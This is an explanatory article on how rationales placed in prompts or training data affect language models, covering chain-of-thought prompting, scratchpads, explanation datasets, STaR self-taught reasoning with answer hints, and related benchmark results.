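# Rationales in training prompts and rationales at inference as guides for language models

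## What a rationale is and where it can be placed

A rationale is a written chain of reasons that leads to an answer or supports it, such as the lines a pupil writes under a word problem before giving the result. Large language models can take rationales as input and can also write them, and researchers use both abilities to get better answers. In inference placement, someone puts rationales into the text the model receives when it is used, without changing the model itself. In training placement, a developer puts rationales, or pieces of them, into the text the model receives during training and leaves them out afterwards, hoping that the model retains something of them.

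A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, called the next-token probability. To write a response, the program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The text it starts from is the prompt. An exemplar is a worked example, often with a rationale, placed in the prompt before the real question. Few-shot prompting uses a few exemplars.

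Training changes the weights, the numbers inside the model that determine those probabilities. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen texts. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes it as updating the parameters "to minimize the cross-entropy loss over all training tokens", which amounts to making each token of the chosen texts more probable given the tokens before it. Reinforcement learning instead uses the model's own attempts. The model (the "policy") writes several responses to a question, a checking program (the "verifier") gives each one a reward, typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and the update makes the better-than-average responses more probable and the others less so. If every attempt fails, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from the question, which is the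 main reason people started adding hints to hard questions.

One more tool is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q over the next token v it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)],

which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Suppose that after "23 − 20 =" one copy of a model gives the token "3" a probability of 0.9 and another copy gives it 0.5, with the rest on "2" in both cases. The divergence of the first from the second is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Training that shrinks this number pulls the second copy towards the first.

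From here on, x stands for the question, r for the rationale and y for the answer. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, write the probability that a model gives a certain answer as

p(y | x) = Σ p(r | x) p(y | x, r),

with the sum running over all the rationales the model might write. Each rationale has some chance of appearing, and once it is on the page it has some chance of leading to y. Putting a good rationale for x into the prompt bypasses the first factor. The answer becomes likelier because p(y | x, r) is high, while p(r | x), the chance that the model would have come up with r by itself, stays exactly where it was. A model that has to reason alone needs p(r | x) to be high for some rationale that works.

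### Input, training target and the model's own writing

Papers use the word "rationale" for text in three different roles, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A rationale can be input in the prompt, which the model conditions on but does not have to reproduce. Exemplars work this way, and so does a reference solution pasted under a question.

A rationale can also be a training target, the text that fine-tuning makes more probable. The prompt may then contain only the question. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways to train a model f: on the answer alone, f(x) → y; on the rationale and then the answer, f(x) → (r, y); and on the answer and then the rationale, f(x) → (y, r). A model trained the third way generates its answer before the rationale at inference, so the rationale can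 improve the answer only through its effect during training.

A model can also write a rationale unaided at inference, before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls such a series of intermediate steps a chain of thought. Its method uses rationales in two roles, which is one source of the confusion. Each exemplar in the prompt contains a question, a chain of thought and an answer, and the model then writes a new chain of thought for the new question.

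Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on grade-school word problems. When they trained it to write the full solution before the answer, it solved 20.6% of the test problems; when they trained it to output the answer directly, it solved 5.2%. The model trained on full solutions also wrote out a solution at test time, while the other did not, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of training on rationales from the effect of writing them at inference.

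### The generation prompt, the loss prompt and the test prompt

Comparing the text that precedes the response at three stages makes the methods easier to tell apart. The generation prompt is the prompt the model receives when it writes a training response. The loss prompt is the prompt the model is conditioned on when the trainer computes the update. The test prompt is the prompt the model receives during evaluation or use.

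The loss prompt doesn't have to match the generation prompt. Once a response has been generated, the trainer can place it after any prompt and compute the model's probability for it there. For example, suppose a model fails at a question, receives a hint, and then writes a correct solution. The update can make that solution more probable after the question with the hint or after the question alone.

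Researchers disagree about whether to keep the hint in the prompt when computing the loss. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) and *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) both keep it. Liao and colleagues argue that training should stay "on-policy", meaning that the update should adjust the same distribution that produced the response. If the trainer samples with the hint and scores without it, the update is no longer the gradient of any on-policy objective, and they report that it is markedly less stable when rewards are rare. In *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) use the hint to guide the attempt but compute the gradient against the original question, so that the model does not come to treat hints as part of the input.

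*Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) also trains the model to answer the question without the hint. This makes the hinted solutions off-policy, which the paper corrects for with importance sampling. The weight of each token in a hinted solution is its probability under the current model given the question alone, divided by its probability under the earlier model given the question and the hint. Without regularization, steps the model would almost never take unaided get almost no weight, even though the hint was meant to produce those steps. The paper therefore uses a regularized version of the weight.

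If the hint stays in the loss prompt, the model trains on a response to the same prompt that produced it, but the update strengthens a response to a prompt that no user will type. Removing the hint trains the model directly on the prompt that matters, but on text it would seldom have written in response to that prompt.

The table below shows four families of methods applied to one small problem, adapted from an example by Wei and colleagues. The wording is simplified, and the quoted text is what the model would receive.

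| Method | Generation prompt | Loss prompt | Test prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | None, since there is no training | None, since there is no training | Contains a rationale, for another question: "Roger has 5 balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many now? Two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. How many now?" |
| Self-taught reasoning, when the model needs the answer as a hint | Contains a rationale for another question, and the answer to this one: "Roger has 5 balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many now? Two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. How many now? 9 (CORRECT)" | No answer and no rationale: "A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. How many now?" | No answer and no rationale: "A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. How many now?" |
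| Hinted reinforcement learning | Contains part of the rationale: "A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. How many now? Partial solution: 23 − 20 = 3." | Depends on the method: either the same text with the partial solution, or the question alone | No rationale: "A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. How many now?" |
| Self-distillation | No rationale: "A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. How many now?" | Two prompts. The student's has no rationale: "A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. How many now?" The teacher's has all of it: "A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. How many now? Here is a reference solution: 23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9." | No rationale: "A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. How many now?" |

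In self-taught reasoning, the rationale that the model writes ("They had 23 and used 20, which leaves 3...") becomes the training target, and Zelikman and colleagues save it as though the model had never received the answer. The self-distillation method in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is the exception, because the model writes nothing while the solution is in its prompt. The solution only changes the next-token probabilities that the student copy learns to match.

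### Why the placement matters

In the few-shot row of the table, the rationale is about tennis balls and the question is about apples. Placing rationales at inference is practical because they don't have to be about the new question, so a person can write a few exemplars once and put them before any number of questions. The weights don't change, so one model can serve many tasks without a large training set, as Wei and colleagues point out. If someone deletes the exemplars, the model behaves as it did before.

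The hints and solutions in the training rows concern the very question that the model has to answer. They are unavailable at inference, since a user who had the solution would not need to ask. Placing them in training prompts therefore has to change the weights so that the model does better on the question alone. This improvement, called transfer, does not follow from success with the hint. Wang and colleagues plot a case without transfer, in which training reward rose quickly with hints that gave away part of the solution, while accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, stagnated. *QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also put partial solutions in the training prompts, but accuracy without them kept improving, even though the training did not require the model to produce the missing part itself. A rising reward under hinted prompts is therefore poor evidence of what a model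 has learned, which should be judged by its score under the test prompt.

The idea of training with information that will later be missing is older than any of these methods. Vashist and Vapnik (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, developed it from an earlier afterword by Vapnik. They observed that the teacher plays almost no role in standard machine learning, whereas human teachers add explanations, comments and comparisons to their examples, which they called privileged information. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) formalizes this. An ordinary learner receives pairs (x, y), while the privileged learner receives triplets (x, x\*, y), where x\* is whatever the teacher adds, but must still learn a rule that uses x alone. In one of their examples, x is the image of a biopsy, y is whether it shows cancer, and x\* is the pathologist's written report, which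 exists for past patients but takes too long to obtain during an operation.

Vapnik and Izmailov also give a reason to expect a gain, at least for support vector machines, a classical method for sorting data into two classes. If some rule in the permitted set separates the training data perfectly, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of examples. If none does, part of the bound shrinks only as 1/√ℓ, and a guarantee that would otherwise take 320 examples can take 100,000. A teacher who could reveal how far the best rule falls short on each training example would restore the 1/ℓ rate. Vapnik and Izmailov concede that no real teacher knows those numbers. A real explanation helps only as far as it can substitute for them.

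The theorem does not carry over to language models, but the vocabulary does. Zhao and colleagues call the reference solution in the teacher's prompt "privileged information". One seemingly important difference is that in the older method, x\* feeds a separate correcting function, and the final rule never has access to it. A language model that trains with the hint in its loss prompt processes x and x\* with the same weights, and nothing in the set-up prevents it from learning to rely on x\*.

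### The benchmarks

The three test sets that recur in these experiments score only the final answer. This makes checking easy, but a model can get credit for a right answer that follows a faulty rationale.

*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) has 12,247 five-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Crowd workers wrote them from a graph of related concepts, and people answer them with 89% accuracy.

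Cobbe and colleagues introduced GSM8K, a dataset of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. Each problem takes two to eight steps to solve and comes with a solution in ordinary language.

AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a three-hour contest that the Mathematical Association of America runs for strong high-school students. It has 15 questions, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The best models answer almost every question correctly. Vals AI's *AIME* (2026), a leaderboard that no longer tests new models, showed a top score of 98.13% in April 2026. Most of the hint experiments use far smaller models, for which the contest is still hard. The two papers set each year have only 30 questions in total, so each question is worth more than three percentage points, and Li and colleagues average over 32 attempts at each.

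## From explanation datasets to rationales in the prompt, 2018 to 2022

### Training on human explanations

Training models on human-written explanations took a lot of work and sometimes changed accuracy only a little, as two datasets from 2018 and 2019 show.

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added explanations to SNLI, a collection of 570,000 pairs of English sentences. Each pair has a label that shows whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers saw the pair and its label and explained the label in their own words. For example, one pair labeled "contradiction" is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". The worker explained that holding a stick implies using hands.

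The explanations came from 6,325 workers, who first highlighted the decisive words and then wrote an explanation that had to use at least half of them. Automatic checks blocked very short answers and copies of the sentences, but 11% of the explanations followed empty templates, such as "Just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]", and workers had to rewrite these. The final error rate was 9.62%, and about twice that for pairs labelled as implications.

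Camburu and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, an older design than today's language models, to output the label and then an explanation of it. This is the f(x) → (y, r) arrangement, with the rationale as a training target. Label accuracy was 83.96%, against 84.01% for the same network without explanations. They also reversed the order, so that one network wrote an explanation of the pair and another chose the label from that explanation alone. Accuracy fell to about 81.7%. The second network chose the right label 96.83% of the time when given a human explanation, so the hard part was getting the first network to write a good one. The researchers judged 64% of the explanations correct in a sample of 100 from the better of two designs.

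Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, collected explanations for an early version of CommonsenseQA with three answer choices and 7,610 training questions. For each question, one worker who knew the correct answer wrote an explanation. The researchers then fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to choose among the answers, and varied when it received the explanations.

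Without explanations, BERT answered 63.8% of 950 held-out questions correctly. With human explanations in the input during training but not at test time, it answered 65.5% correctly. This is training placement in the strict sense, since the model never writes a rationale itself. Accuracy rose to 72.6% when a second language model, trained on the human explanations, supplied explanations both in training and at test time. With human explanations at both stages, accuracy reached 89.8%, but that is an upper limit rather than a fair score, because the people who wrote the explanations knew the answers, and 58% of the explanations contained them.

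The larger gain disappeared on a harder version of the dataset with five choices per question. There the baseline scored 56.7%, the model with human explanations only in training scored 58.2%, and the model with machine-written explanations scored 55.7%. The gain from using explanations only in training was small on both versions. On the first, it was 1.7 points, or about 16 of 950 questions, which chance could easily produce, though the similar gain on the second makes a real effect more plausible. A rationale about the question being answered can also lower accuracy. When Rajani and colleagues replaced the explanations of 50 questions with misleading ones, accuracy dropped from 60% to 30%, well below the 50% that the model reached without any explanation.

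### Scratchpads

A short program can print every intermediate step in arithmetic or computer code, so nobody has to pay for rationales in these areas. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained language models on such steps. They reasoned that a model does a fixed amount of computation before it outputs each token, so if the answer has to come first, a long sum gets no more computation than a short one. They therefore had the model write its intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before the answer. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad records that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, and that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8.

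They fine-tuned models of up to a billion parameters on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits, then tested them on numbers with nine and ten. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, while those with one did better the larger they were. On evaluating polynomials, the scratchpad raised accuracy from 31.8% to 50.7% after fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, it raised the accuracy of a 137-billion-parameter model from 8.8% to 20.1% when the prompt included four worked examples.

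Scratchpads did not help everywhere, because a model has to learn to write the trace before the trace is useful. On predicting the output of real Python programs, with a training set of only 374 programming problems, the model with a scratchpad solved 5.1% of the test problems and the model without one solved 10.3%. Adding about 17,000 programs written by a language model to the training set reversed the order, with the scratchpad model solving 17.3% and the other model 5.1%.

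In one of their smaller experiments, Nye and colleagues took models that had learned addition with a scratchpad and trained them further to output the sum directly. If the models had learned something about addition from the steps that they could use without writing them out, they should have beaten models trained on direct answers from the start, but they showed no significant benefit. The test was clean, though limited to one task and small models, and in it the rationales helped only while the model could write them out.

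### Chain-of-thought prompting

Fine-tuning on rationales takes thousands of them, but Wei and colleagues used only eight in their few-shot prompts for most of their arithmetic tests. The new question follows the exemplars in the same layout. Because every exemplar answer begins with reasoning, the model is far more likely to begin its own answer that way. They compared this with "standard prompting", which uses the same questions and answers without the reasoning, so the model answers at once.

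Write e for the exemplars. The formula from the previous section becomes

p(y | x, e) = Σ p(r | x, e) p(y | x, r, e).

Exemplars about other questions help mainly by making the model more likely to write a useful rationale for x. They can't bypass the first factor as a solution to x can, so the model still has to be able to write such a rationale, which is probably why the method depends so strongly on model size. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems that three families of models solved in the tests by Wei and colleagues.

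| Model | Parameters | Standard prompting | Chain-of-thought prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The small models wrote fluent but illogical chains of thought, which made them score slightly worse than when they answered directly. The largest PaLM model beat the previous best score of 55%, which a fine-tuned GPT-3 had reached with a separately trained verifier. These models have long since been replaced, so the differences between prompts are now more interesting than the scores themselves.

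The gains came mostly on problems with several steps. PaLM scored 94.1% with either prompt on one set of single-step problems, while on MultiArith, a set of multi-step problems, its score rose from 42.2% to 94.7%. On CommonsenseQA, PaLM gained less than two points and GPT-3 lost six.

Wei and colleagues also tested which part of the method mattered, using the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model on GSM8K. To check whether the extra tokens help simply by giving the model more computation, they had it write a row of dots before the answer, as long as the equation it needed. It scored 6.4%, the same as with standard prompting. Writing only an equation gave 5.4%. In another test, the exemplars kept their full rationales but put them after the answers, so the model had the same reasoning in its prompt but answered before writing any of its own. It scored 6.1%. On these problems, then, rationales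 in the prompt helped only because they led the model to write a rationale before answering.

### One sentence in place of the exemplars

If exemplars work by getting the model to write its reasoning, a shorter prompt might do the same. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) removed the exemplars and began the answer with "Let's think step by step", and the model continued with its reasoning. A second prompt contained the question, that reasoning and the words "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", so that the model would finish with a number.

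The sentence "Let's think step by step" supplies no rationale, but adding it to the prompt raised accuracy on MultiArith from 17.7% to 78.7% with text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Accuracy was 93.0% with eight exemplars that included rationales and 33.8% with eight that did not. Small models did not benefit from the added sentence, just as they had not benefited from exemplars with rationales, and scores on CommonsenseQA fell slightly.

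Accuracy depended mostly on whether the added wording encouraged reasoning. "Let's think about this logically" gave 74.5%, and "First," gave 77.3%. "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%, both close to the model's accuracy without any added sentence.

Kojima and colleagues also tried exemplars from the wrong task. They put multiple-choice commonsense questions, with rationales, before problems from AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. The model's accuracy was 31.9%, compared with 22.4% for the question alone and 39.0% with exemplars about algebra. The commonsense rationales don't show how to do algebra, so most of the gain over the question alone must have come from the layout. On MultiArith, where the answer is a number and not a letter, the same exemplars gave 27.0%, which is 50 points below its accuracy with the one sentence and no exemplars.

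### Explanations that come after the answer

Wei and colleagues found no benefit when the rationale followed the answer, but they tested this mainly on arithmetic and other step-by-step tasks. In *Can language models learn from explanations in context?*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) added explanations after the answers in few-shot prompts for a wider range of tasks. They compared the explanations with matched control text to check that any benefit didn't come simply from adding words. The explanations did better than the controls, but only in large models.

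Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, compared explaining before answering with explaining after. They tested four models on three tasks that require reasoning about a given text: a synthetic puzzle about who knows whom, questions over several encyclopedia paragraphs, and e-SNLI, with 250 test examples each. When the model answers first, any gain must come from conditioning on the explanations in the prompt.

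Explanations sometimes improved performance. On the synthetic puzzle, text-davinci-002 scored 72.0% without explanations, 81.1% with explanations after the answers and 86.9% with explanations before them. On the other two tasks, explanations after the answers did not help this model, while explanations before them added five to six points. The three other models improved little or got worse. OPT, an openly available model of GPT-3's size, fell from 40.5% to 29.6% on the puzzle when the explanation came before the answer. InstructGPT, an earlier instruction-trained model, fell from 56.8% to 41.8% on e-SNLI.

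The "unreliability" in the paper's title refers to the explanations that the models wrote after seeing sound exemplars. On the puzzle, when InstructGPT explained before answering, 27% of its explanations misstated the text it was given, and 35% did not lead to the answer it gave. A misstated explanation usually came with a wrong answer, so Ye and Durrett had a program discard any answer whose explanation did not match the text and move on to the model's next candidate. When the model explained after answering, this raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%.

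### Exemplars with invalid reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting may work because the model learns a procedure from the exemplars and applies it to the new question. Alternatively, the model may have acquired the skill in its earlier training, and the exemplars only bring it out and set the format of the response. Exemplars with wrong reasoning should distinguish these explanations, since a model that learns a procedure from them would learn a bad one.

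In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) wrote exemplars with invalid rationales by hand. In one of them, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, they eat 35, and the question is how many are left. A valid rationale adds 32 and 42 and subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one computes that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39. The final answer is correct and the text is still about Leah's chocolates, but the steps don't support the answer.

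They also made one version in which the parts of the rationale appeared in scrambled order and another in which the rationale was unrelated to the question. In the second, a calculation about Patricia's hair, with different numbers, followed the question about chocolates. The table lists their results alongside those of Kojima and colleagues. All figures are percentages of GSM8K problems that text-davinci-002 solved; Wang and colleagues used a random sample of 800.

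| Prompt | Kojima and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 10.4 | not tested |
| "Let's think step by step" | 40.7 | not tested |
| Exemplars with answers only | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Exemplars with valid rationales | 48.7 | 48.5 |
| Exemplars with invalid but relevant rationales | not tested | 39.5 |
| Exemplars with rationales in scrambled order | not tested | 23.1 |
| Exemplars with irrelevant rationales | not tested | 11.0 |

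The model did not imitate the bad logic in invalid exemplars. When its answer was right, its reasoning was almost always valid, and it made the same kinds of mistakes as with valid exemplars. But it did imitate irrelevance, writing about something other than the question in 15 of the 20 responses examined from the last condition. The model therefore learned a good deal from the exemplars, such as to stay on topic and put the steps in order, but little about which steps follow logically from others.

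Wang and colleagues conclude that validity "matters only a small portion" and that the exemplars mainly elicit skills from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Their results support a somewhat weaker claim. They point out that invalid exemplars keep over 80% of the accuracy, but a model with no rationales in its exemplars already scores 15.4%. Valid rationales add 33 points to that score, and invalid ones add 24, or about 73% as much. The nine-point gap is real. The model solved 196 problems with only one of the two prompts, 134 with the valid exemplars and 62 with the invalid ones.

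The one-sentence prompt is better evidence for elicitation because it gives the model no exemplar to learn from. On GSM8K, it produced about four fifths of the improvement that eight exemplars with rationales produced over the bare question. Results on a toy task, joining the last letters of the words in a name, also support elicitation. Wei and colleagues gave PaLM exemplars that spelled out the whole method for two-word names, and it solved 63.0% of four-word names. That looks as if the model learned a procedure from the prompt and extended it, but text-davinci-002 solved 57.6% of four-word names with "Let's think step by step" and no demonstration of the method, up from 0.2% without the sentence.

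Some results still favour the first reading. Wei and colleagues tried to write a prompt that would make a model reverse a list of five items. Two of them failed despite trying hard, while a third wrote exemplars with which the model solved the task perfectly. On a task about tracking coin flips, LaMDA scored 99.6% with one author's rationales and 71.4% with another's. Such large differences between competent writers would be surprising if exemplars only switched on a finished skill. The Python experiments by Nye and colleagues are a mixed case. From three examples, the model picked up an unusual line-by-line trace format well enough to improve from 11% to 26.5% on simple synthetic programs. But it kept failing to use the examples' variable name for the final value, and its accuracy under strict scoring was roughly zero.

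For school arithmetic, elicitation seems to explain most of the gain, while a smaller part depends on sound reasoning in the exemplars. It is less clear how far this applies to unfamiliar tasks. Wang and colleagues tested arithmetic and multi-step factual questions, both of which were common in the models' pretraining data. Corrupting the exemplars did less harm to models with more prior knowledge of the task. Flan-PaLM, which Google had fine-tuned on rationales for these kinds of task, showed no significant loss under any of the corruptions. If a model had no existing skill at a task, the exemplars would have to supply the procedure, and Wang and colleagues call for benchmarks of such tasks.

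## Self-taught reasoning with the answer as a hint, 2022 to 2024

A model that sometimes writes a good rationale when prompted can produce its own training data. Zelikman and colleagues built STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, on this idea. Few-shot prompting had already removed the need for thousands of human-written rationales, but it usually scored lower than fine-tuning on answers alone. STaR starts with a few worked examples and a large set of questions with answers but no rationales, and the model writes the missing rationales.

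### The STaR loop

Call the original pretrained model M. Each round has six steps.

1. Put the exemplars before every training question, and have the current model write a rationale and an answer.
2. Keep the rationales that end in the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, mark the correct answer in the prompt and have the model write a new rationale. Zelikman and colleagues call this "rationalization".
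4. Keep the new rationales that end in the correct answer, and delete the mark from the saved question.
5. Fine-tune M on everything kept in steps 2 and 4.
6. Go back to step 1 with the fine-tuned model, and stop when accuracy levels off.

In step 3, the exemplars also mark the correct choice, which shows the model how to use the mark. The question in one exemplar is "Where do you put your grapes just before checking out?", and the choices are a mouth, a grocery cart, a supermarket, a fruit basket and a fruit market. In the hinted prompt, the second choice reads "grocery cart (CORRECT)", and the exemplar's rationale concludes that a grocery cart "makes the most sense for holding grocery items". The question that the model failed follows the exemplars, with its correct choice marked in the same way. One such question was how a dog is likely to communicate with another dog. With "bark" marked,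 the model wrote that dogs bark to communicate with each other, and chose "bark". The saved example contains the question and the unmarked choices, followed by that rationale and answer.

Step 5 always restarts from M because training the same model round after round risks overfitting, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. Step 3 keeps the loop from stalling, because without it the model would learn nothing from the questions it fails.

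### What knowing the answer changes

Steps 1 and 2 amount to a rough form of reinforcement learning. Suppose the aim is to maximize J, the expected number of correct answers over the training set. With r̂ and ŷ for the rationale and answer that the model writes, its gradient is

∇J = Σ E[ 1(ŷ = y) ∇ log p(r̂, ŷ | x) ],

where the sum runs over the questions. The term ∇ log p(r̂, ŷ | x) is the change in the weights that makes this rationale and answer more probable. The term 1(ŷ = y) is one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, so wrong attempts drop out, just as they do in step 2. STaR only approximates this gradient. It takes a single attempt at each question by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and it makes many updates on the same batch of rationales.

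Rationalization changes where the rationales come from. Without a hint, the model draws them from p(r | x). With the answer in view, it should ideally draw them from

p(r | x, y) = p(r | x) p(y | x, r) / p(y | x),

which is Bayes' rule. Suppose the model could write only three rationales for a question. One is wrong, one is sound, and one is lucky, meaning that its reasoning is bad but it often ends in the right answer anyway.

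| Rationale | Chance that the model writes it | Chance that it leads to the right answer | Product | Share given the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.13 |
| Sound | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| Lucky | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The products add up to 0.265, which is the model's chance of answering correctly, and dividing each product by 0.265 gives the last column. Conditioning on the answer more than triples the share of the sound rationale. It also nearly doubles the share of the lucky one, because it favours any rationale that tends to lead to the correct answer.

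Random sampling without a hint gives the same shares once the attempts with wrong answers are discarded. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 265 would reach the right answer, 35 with wrong rationales, 180 with sound ones and 50 with lucky ones. So in principle the hint only saves time. It saves little on this question, where one attempt in four succeeds, and a great deal on a question where one in a thousand does.

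A model with "(CORRECT)" in its prompt samples rationales from a different distribution, which need not resemble p(r | x, y). Zelikman and colleagues suggest treating rationalization as an off-policy estimate of ∇J, but STaR applies no importance weights, so a rationale that the model would almost never write without the hint gets the same weight as any other.

### Results with GPT-J

Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly.

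| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplars with answers only | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| Exemplars with rationales | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR almost matched the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times as large. Most of STaR's gain over fine-tuning on answers came from the filtered rationales in steps 1 and 2. Rationalization added another 3.7 points, or about 45 of the 1,221 test questions.

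On GSM8K, rationalization added 0.6 points, or eight of 1,319 problems, and that run also had ten more rounds of training. Rationalization supplied examples for only 0.5% of the training questions, even though the model failed more than 70% of them unaided. Evidently GPT-J could seldom build a solution even when it had the final number, probably because it is hard to infer the steps from a number, whereas the word "bark" already suggests most of the rationale.

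The hint, here the correct sum, was more useful when the model added numbers of up to five digits with a scratchpad. After one round with rationalization, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32%. Without rationalization, the model mostly improved on longer sums only after it had learned the previous length. After 16 rounds, STaR with rationalization reached 89.5% overall, while a model trained on 10,000 sums without scratchpads reached 76.3%. The two used different amounts of data, since STaR drew 10,000 problems in every round from a pool of 50,000.

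How much the hint helped also depended on whether the prompts used in fine-tuning included exemplars. When Zelikman and colleagues left them out, rationalization raised STaR's CommonsenseQA score from 60.9%, barely better than fine-tuning on answers, to 69.9%. With exemplars, rationalization added less than four points, but those runs produced the best scores.

Another way to get rationales for hard questions is to sample more attempts at a higher temperature, which makes less probable tokens more likely. Zelikman and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 in place of rationalization, and the resulting models were consistently worse than those trained with neither rationalization nor higher temperatures. More of the correct answers came from incorrect reasoning, and in arithmetic the scratchpads became nonsense. Generating ten samples also takes about ten times as long as generating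 one.

Twenty crowd workers also ranked rationales for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after STaR training. They were 30% more likely to rank the STaR rationale above the few-shot one. They were 74% more likely to prefer it to a human explanation from the dataset by Rajani and colleagues, but some of those explanations were very poor. For example, the explanation for why fungus grows in caves was "Rivers flow trough valleys." The STaR model in this test had trained without rationalization, so the rankings are evidence about filtering and not about the hint.

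### Right answers from bad reasoning

STaR checks only the final answer, so bad rationales get into the training set. Some that Zelikman and colleagues collected are circular. When asked what a singer had after catching his foot on a wire, a model wrote that the answer must be something that would cause him to stumble, and chose "stumble". Other rationales merely restate the question. In one, the model wrote that learning about science would increase knowledge, and chose "increased knowledge".

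The hint can make this worse, because it lets the model reach the right answer without an argument. One question asked where the courthouse of an American town is likely to be, and the correct answer was "center of town". GPT-J wrote that "the capital city is the location of the capital of a state" and then concluded that the courthouse was in the center of town. This rationale passes the filter and is saved as a reason for the answer.

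The filter is weakest on questions where a random guess is often right. In the worked case above, the wrong rationale led to the right answer only 5% of the time. On a five-choice question, a random guess after a worthless rationale is right 20% of the time, which would raise the wrong rationale's share of the kept examples from 0.13 to 0.38. On a yes-or-no question its share would be 0.60, so most of the kept examples would contain bad reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave open how to filter out such rationales. The problem is rare in arithmetic, where a mistake in the scratchpad nearly always makes the sum wrong.

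They left hints in some of the training prompts because the model gradually got worse at rationalization when later rounds omitted the exemplars. This led to a different failure, in which the model learned that the marked choice was always right. Asked where Billy might have been while he waited for his wife to arrive from France, the model wrote that "the airport is a place where people can wait for flights", but then gave the marked answer, "train station". Deleting the mark, as the standard loop does, prevents the model from learning this shortcut. It doesn't remove poor rationales that the mark has already produced, and in 2026 researchers found that fine-tuning a modern reasoning model on answers it wrote with the solution in view could still damage it.

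Even a sensible rationale may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Zelikman and colleagues point out that a model could choose an answer immediately and then write a justification for it. They also warn that STaR will reinforce a biased assumption that helps predict the dataset's answers, and that rationalization can draw out biased answers the model would not have given on its own.

### Hard questions and the TRICE correction

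Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, trace another weakness of STaR to its objective. The gradient of the chance of a correct answer is

∇p(y | x) = p(y | x) ∇ log p(y | x),

so each question's influence is proportional to how well the model already does on it. A question that the model answers with probability 0.265 gets about 26 times the weight of one that it answers with probability 0.01. Rationalization can offset this by supplying a rationale for the hard question, but only when it succeeds.

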